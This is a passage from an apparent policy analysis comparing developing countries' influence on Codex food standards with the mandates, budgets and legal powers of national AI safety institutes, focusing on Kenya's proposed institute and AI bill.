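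In November 2025 the International Baby Food Action Network, an observer group that opposes industry influence at Codex, demanded that public funding of the trust fund "must be written into the Codex Manual" (IBFAN, 2025). The group is right that funding is the weakness, but it's doubtful that a line in the manual would produce the money. The 2013 report records the legal view that FAO and WHO are responsible for raising funds, under their own policies. The Commission can ask them to pay, as it had been doing for years.

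Losing its donors would probably harm a fund for AI evaluation sooner. A food law or a procedural manual costs little to keep, and a laboratory can use the same instruments for some years after a project ends, but an AI institute needs more computing time, and often new tests, for each new model it checks. Its choice of donors is also more awkward. AI companies could easily afford to fund evaluators in poorer countries, but the evaluators would then depend on the firms whose products they judge. WHO's rule on commercial money is meant to prevent this kind of dependence.

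### Helping countries meet standards

The WTO, FAO, WHO, the World Bank Group and the World Organisation for Animal Health created the Standards and Trade Development Facility (STDF), according to Food Safety News' *STDF review is mainly positive about the program's impact* (2024). The STDF funds projects that help developing countries meet requirements on food safety and on animal and plant health, spreads advice on good practice, and runs a network of donors and experts. Its projects mostly help countries comply with existing standards, but they are also relevant to shaping standards, because an agency that can test its own exports for pesticide residues can also send the results to a Codex committee.

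The WTO commissioned Project Economics Consulting to evaluate the STDF's work from 2020 to 2024. The resulting *External Evaluation of the Standards and Trade Development Facility* (2024) provides much more substantial evidence than the public summaries of the Codex funds. To answer 21 questions, the evaluators interviewed about 130 people, surveyed the STDF's partners and its current and former staff, and studied three projects in detail. They did fieldwork in Switzerland, Thailand, Guatemala, El Salvador, Mozambique and South Africa, and also used trade statistics and the STDF's own monitoring data.

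Their method included contribution analysis, in which an evaluator sets out the steps by which a project was supposed to produce a result, looks for evidence that each step took place, and considers what else could have caused the result. It suits small sets of very different projects, such as the STDF's. It can make a causal claim more or less plausible, but it does not directly estimate what would have happened without the project.

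The evaluators concluded that the Standards and Trade Development Facility (STDF) had increased capacity in developing countries. They measured this mainly by its contributions to laws, strategies, structures and procedures, and by better enforcement of health measures in trade. Exports of plants, animals and foods also grew faster in the countries and sectors that had received support than in those used for comparison. Evidence that the projects had reduced poverty was more mixed.

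The export result is the most interesting one because it involves a comparison, but it is easy to overread. The STDF responds to requests, and a government is most likely to request help with an industry that it expects to grow. Suppose that Mozambican fruit growers have found buyers abroad who will sign contracts as soon as the growers can control a pest. They have a strong reason to ask for a project, which growers in a neighbouring country without buyers lack. Mozambique's exports would then probably rise faster than its neighbour's even if the project contributed only part of what was needed. Project-level data also suggested that STDF support had opened new markets, which makes it more likely that the projects contributed to export growth but doesn't show how much.

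The participants may also have made the evaluation more favourable. The main surveys went to partners and staff, who have some stake in the STDF, and 81 of the 136 replied. The evaluators presented their early findings to the STDF's working group, drew up the recommendations with it, and then addressed 120 comments on the draft. This process is sensible if the aim is to correct mistakes and get the recommendations adopted, but it also gave the organisation many chances to contest unfavourable judgments before anyone else saw them.

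### Doubts about measurement

Project Economics Consulting found that the STDF had met both of its programme objectives but had been "only partially successful in measuring its progress." The STDF had not yet fully carried out an important recommendation on measurement from its 2019 evaluation. Some of those involved were frustrated by how hard it was to identify and track the main performance indicators.

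The wording of the objectives partly explains how the organisation could be sure of meeting them while struggling to measure its progress. One called for "more synergies and collaboration" that would drive improvements in developing countries, and the other for greater access to and use of good practices. Neither set a numerical target. Almost any active programme would produce some extra collaboration and some use of its guides, so it's hard to imagine what result would have counted as failure.

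The evaluators also had trouble combining monitoring data from separate projects into results for the whole programme, a common problem when projects vary. If one project trains 40 inspectors and another reduces the number of shipments that foreign ports reject, the two results can't meaningfully be added together. Programmes often respond by counting something all the projects have in common, such as the number of people trained, which may be the least informative thing about them.

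The evaluators feared that some projects might not be able to sustain their results after closing. An earlier STDF review of project evaluations helps explain why good evidence on this is scarce. It recommended that projects be evaluated no more than two years after they end, and that the STDF conduct later evaluations mainly for projects likely to have produced lasting results. It also recommended that evaluators distinguish more clearly between outputs and outcomes, the changes that outputs are supposed to produce.

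Each recommendation is reasonable for a manager. After five years, the staff have moved on and nobody remembers what the project did, and an expensive study of an obvious failure may teach little. But a laboratory can easily run for two years on the supplies and goodwill left by a project, then stop when an instrument breaks and there is no budget to repair it. If evaluators mostly revisit projects that looked promising, the average result will overstate how well the programme worked. Readers would need to know how many projects the evaluators did not revisit.

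The STDF's own finances are not entirely secure either. In November 2025, its secretariat acknowledged that development aid was under pressure worldwide and thanked the donors who had continued to support the STDF (STDF, 2026).

### What an evaluation can establish without a comparison group

Evaluators can confirm a programme's outputs without a comparison group. For the Codex Trust Fund, they need only accounts showing that it paid for 2,359 trips and participant lists showing that the delegates attended.

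Gains in capability, meaning things a country can do that it couldn't do before, are harder to establish but can often be checked directly. Someone could send a food laboratory a sample containing a known amount of a pesticide and see whether it reports the right amount. If the laboratory passes, and three years earlier the country had no instrument that could measure the pesticide, the country has gained a capability. The programme may not be responsible, however, since another donor or the government itself might have bought the instrument. New laws and committees are weaker evidence, because a country can pass a food law that it has no inspectors to enforce. The STDF evaluation provides fairly good evidence of a gain in capability for the projects it studied closely, and weaker evidence for the programme as a whole. The published evidence for the second Codex fund comes largely from what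 the fund and its recipients reported.

Even when the drafts show that a country asked for a change and got it, the country might have succeeded without a programme's help. The published findings on the Codex funds and the STDF do not establish how much influence the programmes added. The STDF evaluation mostly concerned compliance and trade, so there was little reason for it to cover influence.

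An evaluator could have compared countries without FAO and WHO having to refuse help to any at random. The first trust fund sorted countries into groups for support, though some members of the Commission objected to how it did so. Countries just on either side of a dividing line are often similar, so the evaluator could have compared how many written comments they sent, and how many of those the committees accepted, before and after the support began. The second fund took applications in yearly rounds, so countries that won projects in 2018 could have been compared with countries that applied successfully a year or two later, until the later projects started. Both groups had wanted a project and written a good application, which removes some of the difference in motivation that makes the STDF's export figures hard to interpret.

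Even then, the answer would have been rough. The second fund included 62 countries, most of them unlikely to change a standard in any given year, so an evaluator might find no clear difference between the groups even if the projects had worked. Neighbouring countries also coordinate their positions, so a project in Senegal might help Mali before Mali has a project of its own. Counting usable data submissions would probably be better than counting changes won, because submissions are more frequent and a country has more control over them.

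Similar questions arise for programmes run by the bodies that write AI standards. ISO has an action plan for developing countries and pairs experienced committee members with new ones, and the IEC has an affiliate programme for countries that are not full members. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, runs a programme called Bridging the Standardization Gap. ISO's pairing scheme would be one of the easier ones to evaluate, because new members with and without an experienced partner sit on the same committees and work to the same deadlines. An evaluator could compare how many comments each group submits and how many end up in the text. Counting new memberships would be a poor substitute, because the standards bodies from low-income countries in the World Bank's survey sent so few delegates to meetings.

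## Standards that lower-resource states tried to change

In 2004 the EU began turning away a sizeable share of Sri Lanka's cinnamon because some shipments contained sulphur dioxide, a preservative. In July 2006 Codex limited sulphites, the group of chemicals that includes sulphur dioxide, to 150 milligrams per kilogram of herbs and spices. Late that year, the EU changed its own rule to match. In *Codex in Motion*, Wieck and Grant (2021) use this case and four others to compare what happens to developing countries' exports when Codex acts quickly and when it doesn't.

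Codex starts work on a food scare only after exporters persuade their government to raise the problem. Sri Lanka's cinnamon exporters probably did so, since the country is the largest exporter of the Ceylon variety and sells 74% of its crop abroad. But Wieck and Grant do not say who proposed the limit or who supplied the data behind it, so the case is better evidence that Sri Lanka benefited from a standard than that it shaped one.

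Even the benefit is hard to measure. Sri Lanka's cinnamon sales to the EU were about 3.5 times as high in 2019 as in 2005–2006. But sales to the United States grew 3.25-fold over the same period and sales to Mexico nearly 2.5-fold, even though the trouble in 2004 had been with the EU, so much of the growth may have come from rising demand everywhere. Prices also rose. The weight of cinnamon shipped to the EU grew by 5.4% a year, about half as fast as its value.

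Two years is quick for Codex, which takes 4.2 years on average to write a standard. The other fast cases that Wieck and Grant describe also followed a scare. In 2008, 47 countries received Chinese milk products containing melamine, an industrial chemical, and Codex had set limits by July 2010. Also in 2008, melons from Honduras made nearly 60 people in North America ill. Codex adopted hygiene guidance for melon growers in 2012, less than two years after it was proposed. In both cases the importing countries presumably wanted a rule as much as the exporters did.

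### Chocolate and peanuts

Cacao trees absorb cadmium, a toxic metal, from the soil, and some Latin American cacao grows in volcanic soil that is high in cadmium. In 2014 the EU adopted strict limits on cadmium in chocolate. *Contaminant Standards for Cocoa Exports* (Mitchell, 2021) reports that Peru's cocoa exports to the EU then fell by nearly a third, which hurt 40,000 families.

Mitchell, an analyst at a company that tracks contaminant limits, writes that Colombia asked for an international evaluation within months of the EU's decision. Wieck and Grant write that the Codex committee on contaminants first requested one in 2012, so Colombia seems to have helped advance a process already under way. A joint FAO and WHO expert committee, which assesses risks for Codex, found no cause for concern even for people who eat a lot of cocoa products.

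In Mitchell's view, that should have settled the matter. But *Cadmium in chocolate limits put forward in Codex meeting* (Food Safety News, 2021) reports that the experts also found cocoa was a more significant source of cadmium for children, mainly in Europe, who ate only South American cocoa. The EU and Norway cited children's safety when they asked for a lower limit, so their position was less arbitrary than Mitchell suggests.

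Codex began work on a limit for cadmium in chocolate in 2014 but failed to agree on one in 2015 and 2016. In 2017 the committee set up a working group led by Ecuador, Ghana and Brazil, which sorted chocolate by cocoa content so that dark chocolate could have a higher limit than milk chocolate. The Commission adopted limits for the two darkest categories in 2018, according to FAO. In 2019 the committee proposed 0.3 milligrams per kilogram for chocolate with less than 30% cocoa solids, while the EU and Norway wanted 0.1. Mitchell estimates that about 12% of some Latin American exports would fail the higher limit and nearly 40% would fail the lower one.

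The Commission held the proposal back. Mitchell blames the EU, which withdrew its support for the compromise at the last step. Wieck and Grant add that some African countries objected because their exporters already met the EU's stricter limit and stood to lose from a looser one. In 2019, African countries sold the EU $4.2 billion of cocoa beans, while Latin America and the Caribbean sold it almost $500 million.

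Ecuador was still chairing the working group when the committee took up the limit again in 2021, according to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2021). The committee approved the 0.3 limit a second time that May. In November the Commission adopted it, along with a limit for the remaining category of chocolate (Food Safety News, *Codex meeting makes progress; adds session to finish some of its work*, 2021).

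This case is much better evidence of influence than the cinnamon case. Latin American countries led the drafting, the text includes categories they helped devise, and the limit is three times what the EU wanted. But the process took seven years, and a country can shape a standard without regaining its market, because the EU may keep its own stricter limits if it can defend them with a risk assessment. During the Codex negotiations, Egypt, Switzerland and Turkey also began adopting the EU's levels, according to Mitchell.

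India put at least as much effort into a limit for aflatoxins, a type of mould poison, in ready-to-eat peanuts. The EU had set its own limit of 4 micrograms per kilogram in 2010. Codex began work on a limit in 2014, and India chaired the working group, which proposed 10. In 2018 members could not agree on whether the limit should be 10 or 12, and the committee called for new data, according to *Codex Committee on Contaminants in Foods* (2018) by INC, the nut and dried fruit industry's international body. By 2022 INC listed Senegal as India's co-chair, and the group was again asking countries for data.

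The committee dropped the limit in June 2025. INC had opposed it because of deficiencies in the data, and members acknowledged that collection mistakes had left the data incomplete, according to INC's *Committee discontinues work towards ML for total aflatoxins in ready-to-eat peanuts* (2025). INC is an industry group that wanted this outcome, so its account is not neutral, but Leprêtre, who covered the session for a law firm, also reports that the committee wanted new data before it would consider a limit again. The committee first wants countries to apply a revised code of practice on preventing aflatoxin, and Brazil had led the work on that code.

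Wieck and Grant use a trade index to estimate which regions lost out while Codex was deliberating. For each region, they calculate *B*, the EU's share of the region's peanut exports divided by its share of the world's peanut exports. The index is (*B* − 1)/(*B* + 1), so zero means that the region sends the EU the same share of its peanut exports as the world does. Africa's index fell below −0.5 in 2018 and 2019, so *B* was under a third. The steep fall began around 2010, when the EU tightened its limit, although the index had been negative in several earlier years. Latin America's index stayed positive, so exporters there could evidently meet the EU's limit. A Codex limit of 10 might not have helped African growers much, because the EU could have tried to justify keeping its limit of 4.

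### The vote on ractopamine

In July 2012, small delegations had a rare chance to settle a Codex dispute by voting. The dispute was over residue limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs grow faster and leaner. The joint expert committee had reviewed the evidence three times and judged the limits safe. The EU and China, which did not let their own farmers use the drug, opposed the limits.

Ghana asked for a vote and the EU asked for a secret ballot, according to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012). Members voted 92–41 to hold a secret ballot, 68–64 to proceed with a vote on adoption, and 69–67 to adopt the limits. WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* also reports seven abstentions in the final vote, for a total of 143 ballots, consistent with USDA's count of 144 member countries at the session.

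Developing countries were on both sides of the dispute over ractopamine limits. The European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012) lists China, India, Iran, Egypt, Kenya and Zimbabwe among the opponents. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* notes that Brazil, a large meat exporter, gained from the result. Brazil and the Philippines had complained about the delay, according to *Codex focus on science in ractopamine debate* (2012). Ghana's request suggests that it wanted the limits adopted, but does not prove how it voted.

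The ballot was secret, so individual countries' votes are unknown, but the totals allow a rough guess. According to the European Commission, close to 45 European countries, including the EU's members, opposed the limits. If they all voted no, about 22 of the votes against and all 69 votes in favour came from outside Europe. Far fewer than 69 countries outside Europe are rich, so most of the votes in favour probably came from developing countries.

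Attendance mattered because about 40 of Codex's 185 member countries were absent, and two more votes against the limits would have produced a tie and blocked them. But the vote did not change any of the numbers in the text.

China tried to change the substance of the standard by submitting its own studies of residues in pigs, including in the lungs, which people in China eat. According to University of Reading (2011), which reproduces part of the official Codex report, the joint expert committee analysed the studies in 2010 and confirmed its earlier limits. It found no health concern from lungs, because people generally eat them in place of other meat. Work on a separate limit for lung tissue was still pending in 2012. China's data therefore led the experts to consider something they had not looked at before, but did not stop the limits that China opposed.

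A similar dispute over zilpaterol, another growth promoter, ended in a clearer vote in 2023, with 88 in favour, 49 against and 11 abstentions. The United Kingdom had proposed a footnote that might have let countries decline to accept the limits. Senegal, Brazil, Uruguay, the United States and Canada spoke against it, according to USDA's *Report of the United States Delegate to the 46th Session* (2023). In this case, Senegal helped keep the footnote out of the text, though it did so alongside powerful countries.

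### Food labels and social responsibility

Some standards affect too many industries for one exporter to dominate them. In November 2021 Codex adopted guidelines on front-of-pack nutrition labels, the short summaries that tell shoppers how much salt or sugar a product contains. Costa Rica, a middle-income country, helped start this work with New Zealand, and the two had written a project document for it by 2016.

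*Understanding the Politics of Food Regulation and Public Health* uses committee documents from 2016 to 2023 to examine who took part in writing the guidelines. High-income countries made up 47.9% of country representation. Within the national delegations, 59.8% of members came from ministries other than health and 16.1% from industry. Of the observers, who can speak but not vote, 84.2% came from industry and 12.2% from civil society groups representing public health.

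Companies favoured positive messages such as "low in salt", opposed warnings about high sugar, and wanted exemptions for products such as sports foods and baby foods. Public health groups wanted simple labels that would not confuse shoppers. The percentages show who could press these arguments but, like Klotz's attendance counts, they can't show whose arguments won. They also show that a country's delegates do not always come from its government, let alone its health ministry.

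ISO tried to balance participation when it wrote ISO 26000, its 2010 guidance on social responsibility. The national standards bodies of Brazil and Sweden led the working group together, which gave a middle-income country a formal share in running the work. Countries could nominate experts from six groups: government, industry, labour, consumers, non-governmental organizations, and a mixed category that included researchers and consultants. This made it harder for companies to take all the seats in a delegation. However, ISO 26000 sets no requirements that a company could be certified against. Balanced participation is probably easier to agree on when a standard will not be used to block imports.

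### What influence seems to require

In nearly all of these cases, the state had a concentrated national interest. That explains why Ecuador and India were willing to run working groups for years, but not why Ecuador got a limit and India did not. India exported $447 million of peanuts in 2018, far more than Ecuador's $30 million of chocolate exports.

Data explains the difference between the cadmium and peanut cases better than persistence does, since India kept going for longer. The cadmium group could estimate how many shipments would fail at each proposed limit, which gave members specific figures to negotiate over. The peanut group was still asking for usable figures after a decade. China's experience with ractopamine suggests that a country's own data can get its case heard but not guarantee the result it wants.

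Allies helped the Latin American countries, but these cases do not show that developing countries naturally act as a bloc. African cocoa exporters sided with the EU because its strict limit suited them. Nelson, who studied African coalitions in food safety, intellectual property and agricultural trade, considers coalitions a crucial way for African states to influence international institutions, but also describes their difficulties. Coalitions probably hold together most easily when their members sell the same product and face the same obstacle.

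The speed of the cinnamon, melamine and melon decisions also suggests that having no powerful opponent helps a great deal. A country can't do much about that, except perhaps choose issues where it is unlikely to face one.

These conclusions rest on a handful of cases, and successes are more likely to be published. Wieck and Grant, whose research was funded by a USDA grant on Codex, chose products that mattered to developing countries' exports, and they acknowledge that some countries gain when there is no standard. Even in their two delayed cases, governments were willing to persist for years. If an official never finds the data for a discussion paper, a researcher has nothing to write about. Wieck and Grant count 162 proposals for new work that Codex approved between 2010 and 2019. Tracing who made each one, what data they used, and what became of it would test these conditions much better,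 although it would still miss the proposals that failed before approval.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

A laboratory can buy cinnamon in a market and measure its sulphites without asking the exporter. An evaluator can similarly test an AI model that anyone may download, but not a proprietary one, because the company controls access to it.

Aflatoxin tends to be concentrated in a few badly affected nuts, so the test result depends on how many nuts the inspector grinds up, and Codex negotiates sampling plans along with the limits. AI evaluators face a further problem that food inspectors do not, because a model may already have been trained on the test material.

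Codex members can also base their arguments on an estimate of a safe dose. For ractopamine, the joint expert committee set it at up to one microgram per kilogram of body weight a day. Countries without toxicologists benefit from this work, although Leprêtre reports that WHO's budget limited the committee's October 2025 meeting to arsenic. AI risks such as phishing emails have no comparable safe dose. In the Network's agent test, the lead institutes determined what counted as a pass through their scoring instruments. A state that only contributes test tasks therefore has no part in that decision, which in food safety is made largely by an outside body of experts.

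A measurement of cadmium in Ecuadorian cacao from 2015 was still useful in 2021 because the soil had not changed. AI models, however, change within months, so a standard that took 4.2 years would arrive after companies had replaced the models it was written for. Kenya's ten fraud tasks may soon be too easy for new models, or end up in their training data. Persistence is still worthwhile, but mainly for parts of a standard that outlast particular models, such as the definition of a harm or a requirement to test in languages other than English. A state that fought for years over a pass mark would probably have to start again when new models were released.

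Trade law gives food exporters a reason to fight over Codex standards, because the WTO system behind them has binding rulings and the possibility of retaliation, as Lin (2013) explains in *Scientification of Politics or Politicization of Science*. Most AI safety standards have no such force. ISO and IEC standards are a partial exception. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade directs members to use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations, so an ISO or IEC standard could in principle feature in a dispute over an AI product.

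Even a voluntary text can matter a lot in a country with few specialists. In a 2024 survey of Codex members, low- and middle-income countries reported relying on Codex texts as key references when writing regulations, while high-income countries used them selectively, according to Food Safety News' *Codex survey shows overall support but areas to improve*. If governments treat AI guidance the same way, its wording will matter most in lower-income countries, which had the least say in writing it.

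The biggest difference may be that Sri Lanka, Ecuador and India were trying to sell products to richer countries, while lower-resource states are buyers of frontier AI. Exporters in those three countries knew exactly what a bad limit would cost them, but the benefits of a safer model are spread across everyone who uses it, so no industry has an obvious reason to pay for years of meetings.

Some Codex members have objected to standards as buyers. In 2023 Egypt and the United Arab Emirates recorded reservations about limits for a pesticide because they had no national toxicological data on it. Thailand said that the zilpaterol assessment did not cover people who eat other kinds of offal, and the chair replied that members could propose new work on those tissues. A government that complains that an AI test leaves out its main language could easily get the same answer. It would then need the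 data and staff to do the work, or an ally that had them.

The lesson about data therefore applies to AI evaluation better than the lesson about exports does. Kenya cannot match a frontier lab's knowledge of its own model, but Kenyan banks and mobile-money companies probably know more than the lab does about how fraudsters talk to Kenyan customers. Because these companies also lose money when the fraud succeeds, they are about the closest equivalent in this field to cinnamon exporters.

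## The mandates, staff, budgets and legal powers of national AI institutes

Kenya was one of nine institutes that took part in the Network's agent test in July 2025, but a year later its government was still proposing to set up an AI safety institute. The technology ministry invited comments on a draft AI policy between 21 July and 4 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy opened consultation*. The government promised in the draft to create a Kenya AI Safety Institute that would assess high-risk systems before they were widely used, The Star (2026) reported.

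The Kenyan staff who wrote the ten fraud tasks therefore probably worked from an existing government office, without a law or budget to guarantee that the work would continue. Kenya seems to have joined the Network under the same arrangement. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, represented it at the founding meeting in November 2024, and KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* named no Kenyan institute. A few capable officials can maintain a membership for a while, but Kenya may lose their knowledge when they leave.

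### Kenya's plans

As planned, the institute would do most of an evaluator's work. Techpoint Africa lists model testing, benchmarking, incident tracking and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

The institute's funding is much less certain. *AI budget gap raises election preparedness fears* (Kihaki) reports that the government has no dedicated budget allocation for AI. The Standard puts the cost of the 2025–2030 national AI strategy at 152 billion shillings, about $1.18 billion, and notes that the government has not fully worked out how to pay for it. Kenya may still spend something on AI, since a ministry can fund a small team from its general budget. Foreign donors might also pay for the institute, since most of Kenya's AI research money already comes from foreign grants and multinational companies (International Science Council, 2026). The institute would then have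 the same weakness as the Codex Trust Fund.

The power to question developers would come from a separate bill, Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill. It would create an AI commissioner who could register AI systems, audit them and investigate breaches, according to HapaKenya's *A summary of the Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026). The Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) dates the first reading to 2 April 2026, and Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026) still showed the bill at the second-reading stage in late August. Vellum's *Examining Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges* reports that some technology policy specialists consider the bill premature and too close to the EU's approach.

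The draft policy, the bill and a Cabinet committee on AI that the government formed on 30 June 2026 emerged within months of each other. CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* raises the question of whether they will fit together. If they don't, the commissioner might have the power to request test results from companies while the staff who can interpret them work at the institute.

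International agreements, which officials can sign without employing any evaluators, have moved faster than the institute. In September 2026 Kenya was working on an AI safety declaration with Australia, the UK and others, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026). The same month, Kenya signed a joint declaration with Anthropic, a frontier lab, on skills, research, safety and uses of AI in government, according to Nyambura's *Kenya signs AI deal with Claude to boost public-sector skills*.

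### Announced bodies and working ones

Five other countries show how much the word "institute" can cover.

| Country | Body | Stage | Known funding | Legal hold on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | AI Safety Institute | Proposed in July 2026 | No dedicated AI budget | Bill at second-reading stage |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | Established | About $2 million for trust and safety | Non-binding guidelines |
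| Brazil | AI and sector regulators | New powers proposed | About $7 million for trust and safety | Bill would require risk assessments |
| Nigeria | National institute for AI and robotics | Proposed in a bill | Not stated | Bill with penalties |
| Rwanda | Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution | Working since 2020 | $7.5 million agreement for AI applications | National policy |
| United Kingdom | AISI | Working since 2023 | About $65 million in 2025 | Voluntary commitments, as of 2024 |

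The funding figures for India, Brazil and the UK come from Dias's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, published in early 2026 by the non-profit Partnership on AI. Dias counts India's institute as already existing, although India does not belong to the Network. But a civil society group and other researchers carried out the Indian tests that Dias describes, so the tests are evidence of Indian skill rather than of what the institute does. Dias also classes India's 2025 AI governance guidelines as non-binding, so they would not oblige a developer to hand over anything.

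Brazil has concentrated on legislation. Dias explains that under its proposed AI law, different categories of AI system would need risk and impact assessments, and regulators could accredit the professionals who check them. This could produce substantial testing without a large state laboratory if Brazil has enough professionals to accredit.

Four combined AI bills passed their second reading in Nigeria's House of Representatives in December 2024. One would establish the national institute. Another would require developers to assess risks, but Okolo and Raji point out that it does not sort risks into levels and lacks the technical detail needed to apply it.

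Rwanda's centre is operating, but it designs policy and runs pilot projects. Its $7.5 million agreement with the Gates Foundation, worth more than three times India's allocation for trust and safety, is for using AI in health, farming and education. A country can therefore attract substantial funding for AI without gaining much ability to evaluate it. Ghana's planned $250 million AI development centre may also add little evaluation capacity.

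### Money, staff and power in the richer institutes

Dias gives 2025 allocations of $82 million for the American institute, $65 million for the British one, $51 million for the EU's AI Office and $36.5 million for Canada's institute. These figures measure different things. The American figure comes from a budget request. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 snapshot from the Centre for Future Generations, puts actual American funding for 2024–25 at $10 million. The Canadian figure appears to be the C$50 million set aside for five years, and the EU figure looks like the AI Office's €46.5 million set-up budget.

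The ranking of the rich institutes is therefore unreliable. The British institute has about 32 times the funding India allocated, and a gap that large is harder to attribute to flaws in the comparison. If India's $2 million has to last several years, the real gap is even larger.

Britain's AI institute spent early on staff. Within 81 days of appointing its leader, it had hired people with more than 50 years of combined technical experience at frontier labs, according to the Centre for Future Generations. It was also publishing evaluations while most other institutes were still setting up. It relied on voluntary commitments from developers, and some labs told the centre that they worked with the British institute because it did the best work. That evidence is anecdotal, but if it is right, an institute can gain access through skill even where no law requires it. This would be harder for a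 new institute in Nairobi, which needs access to develop the skill.

In 2024 the EU's AI Office was the only one of these bodies with regulatory powers, but more than 104 days after its launch it still had no chief scientist and no head of its safety unit. Kenya's bill could leave a commissioner with powers but without senior staff for much longer, because Kenya has fewer specialists to recruit.

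### What practitioners say gets in the way

Dias's study draws on interviews with 20 people who test, audit or otherwise check AI systems in East and Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa. They included people from civil society, universities and firms that sell such checks.

Many of them named lack of computing power as a major obstacle. Dias cites Google's cloud service, where renting processors for AI work costs from about $500 a month for the weakest to $64,000 for the strongest. A year at the top rate would cost $768,000, over a third of India's allocation. A single large evaluation can be cheaper. HELM, a Stanford project that tested 30 models on 42 scenarios, cost $38,001 in fees for access to closed models and took about 19,500 hours of processor time on open ones. An institute with $2 million could afford that, since the fees are about 2% of its budget and the processor time equals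 one processor running for just over two years. It would struggle to run the most powerful machines all year and also pay people to use them, and a university group would struggle more.

Dias estimates that testing a medium or large model takes at least four to eight high-end processors. This is a loose guide, because it relies on a benchmark of how quickly hardware trains models rather than one for safety testing.

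One interviewee said that in many developing countries, bodies that already certify other products also lack the money and staff to add AI to their work. Dias adds that training is expensive and that specialists often emigrate for better pay, so a country may lose the evaluators it paid to train.

One interviewee described weak legal demand for AI checks, saying that the companies in developing countries that get them are mainly those with foreign clients, and that they do so because of rules such as the EU's AI Act. Other interviewees thought that strict privacy laws made testing harder. To assess AI safety legally, AICE Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, had to leave data on the devices that held it and use costly encryption. Dias believes that removing names and other identifying details could have protected people's privacy equally well at much lower cost.

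Interviews like these are good evidence that an obstacle exists and of how it works, but twenty interviews across three continents can't show how common each obstacle is or which matters most. Dias doesn't list government officials among the groups interviewed, so the study provides little direct evidence about what stops a ministry from opening an institute. Assurance firms would earn more if the law required assurance, so their complaints about weak demand should be given somewhat less weight.

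Dias argues that developing countries have reason to fear diplomatic backlash, but does not attribute this fear to any interviewee. Dias's reasoning is that the United States threatened tariffs in response to European technology rules, and most developing countries could not withstand that kind of pressure, especially if they depend on foreign aid. This is plausible, but it rests on what happened to the EU. A case of a developing country dropping an AI rule after a threat would be much stronger evidence.

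### Differences among developing countries

Several of these obstacles are far more serious in Rwanda than in India. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) sorts developing countries by their capability and their aims for AI governance. It assesses capability in five areas: infrastructure, research, capital and industry, skills, and regulation. It judges governments' aims by their strategies, draft laws, budgets and foreign partnerships.

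This gives four types of country. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Ghana are "development-first" countries, which have limited means and mainly want AI to improve services such as health and farming. Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia are "rule-balancing", meaning they rely on flexible regional guidelines. India and Brazil are "sovereignty-shaping" because they have enough market power, money or diplomatic weight to pursue their own rules. Many small island states are "external-embedding" and largely adopt templates that others have written.

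The countries differ widely in government readiness for AI and in number of data centres. In an index of how ready 195 governments are to use AI, Brazil ranks 22nd, India 27th, Malaysia 38th, Kenya 68th, Nigeria 70th and Rwanda 74th. India has 296 data centres, Brazil 214, Malaysia 115, Nigeria 28, Kenya 19 and Rwanda three.

These figures show that the group is very uneven, but they are less useful for judging who could test a model. A data centre may be a few racks of ordinary servers or a huge AI facility, and its owner may have no reason to let a government institute use it. Even the counts are rough, as Cai and Guan give the United States more than 5,400 data centres in one passage and 4,438 in another.

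The types don't follow capability very closely either. Uruguay ranks 55th for readiness but falls into the type with the weakest capability, while Mexico, at 77th, is in the type with the strongest. Cai and Guan warn that countries can straddle types and that the scheme is not a ranking. The scheme is most useful as a reason not to design one programme for all developing countries. India already has people who can build tests, and may gain most from legal access to models and a bigger budget. Rwanda would need machines and specialists before that access helped much.

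### Leverage without a laboratory

A government can sometimes change what a developer does without testing anything. The *Kenya AI Strategy* (2025), published by Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy, lists several attempts by privacy regulators to do this. Italy's regulator temporarily blocked OpenAI from processing personal data, South Korea's fined the company for failing to report a data breach, and Japan's warned it about collecting sensitive data without consent.

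The Italian case did change a developer's conduct. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy in 2023 and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and a way for users to object to the use of their data in training. The regulator could check these changes by opening the website, but it would have needed an evaluator to find out whether ChatGPT had become less likely to help a fraudster. This kind of leverage therefore works best on conduct that a regulator can see without testing the model.

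Italy also had the backing of other EU regulators, which share the same privacy law and formed a joint task force on ChatGPT, so OpenAI could not have escaped the problem by leaving the Italian market. Kenya has a data protection law too, but no comparable bloc to help enforce it. The closest model in the ministry's strategy is a group of Ibero-American privacy regulators that began a coordinated action on ChatGPT.

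India and Brazil might be able to negotiate with developers on their own. They are the second- and third-largest sources of visitors to ChatGPT, with 16% and 5.8% of the total, according to figures from a marketing firm that Dias cites. Many of these visitors presumably use the free version, but a developer that hopes to turn them into paying customers has good reason to negotiate.

A small country has less leverage over a developer, because the developer can leave. Suppose a government requires an annual safety test in its two main languages that costs a company $300,000, but the company earns only $200,000 a year there. The company would save money by withdrawing. Residents would then lose the product or switch to a rival that ignores the rule, and may be no safer than before. Fines also give a small country limited leverage. Kenya's bill includes a fine of 5 million shillings (about $39,000),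 according to Citizen Digital's *Senate Bill seeks establishment of AI Commissioner office*, which is a negligible amount for a frontier lab.

A developer's threat to leave a small market is less convincing when compliance costs almost nothing. The EU's AI Act already requires some developers to document their models for the authorities. A small state could require a copy of those documents as a condition of sale, which would cost the company much less than a new test. However, Dias notes that US companies cannot give foreign authorities people's private communications, even with the names removed, unless a suitable treaty or agreement is in place. That could prevent an evaluator from studying real conversations, but it would not obviously prevent a developer from sharing its own test results.

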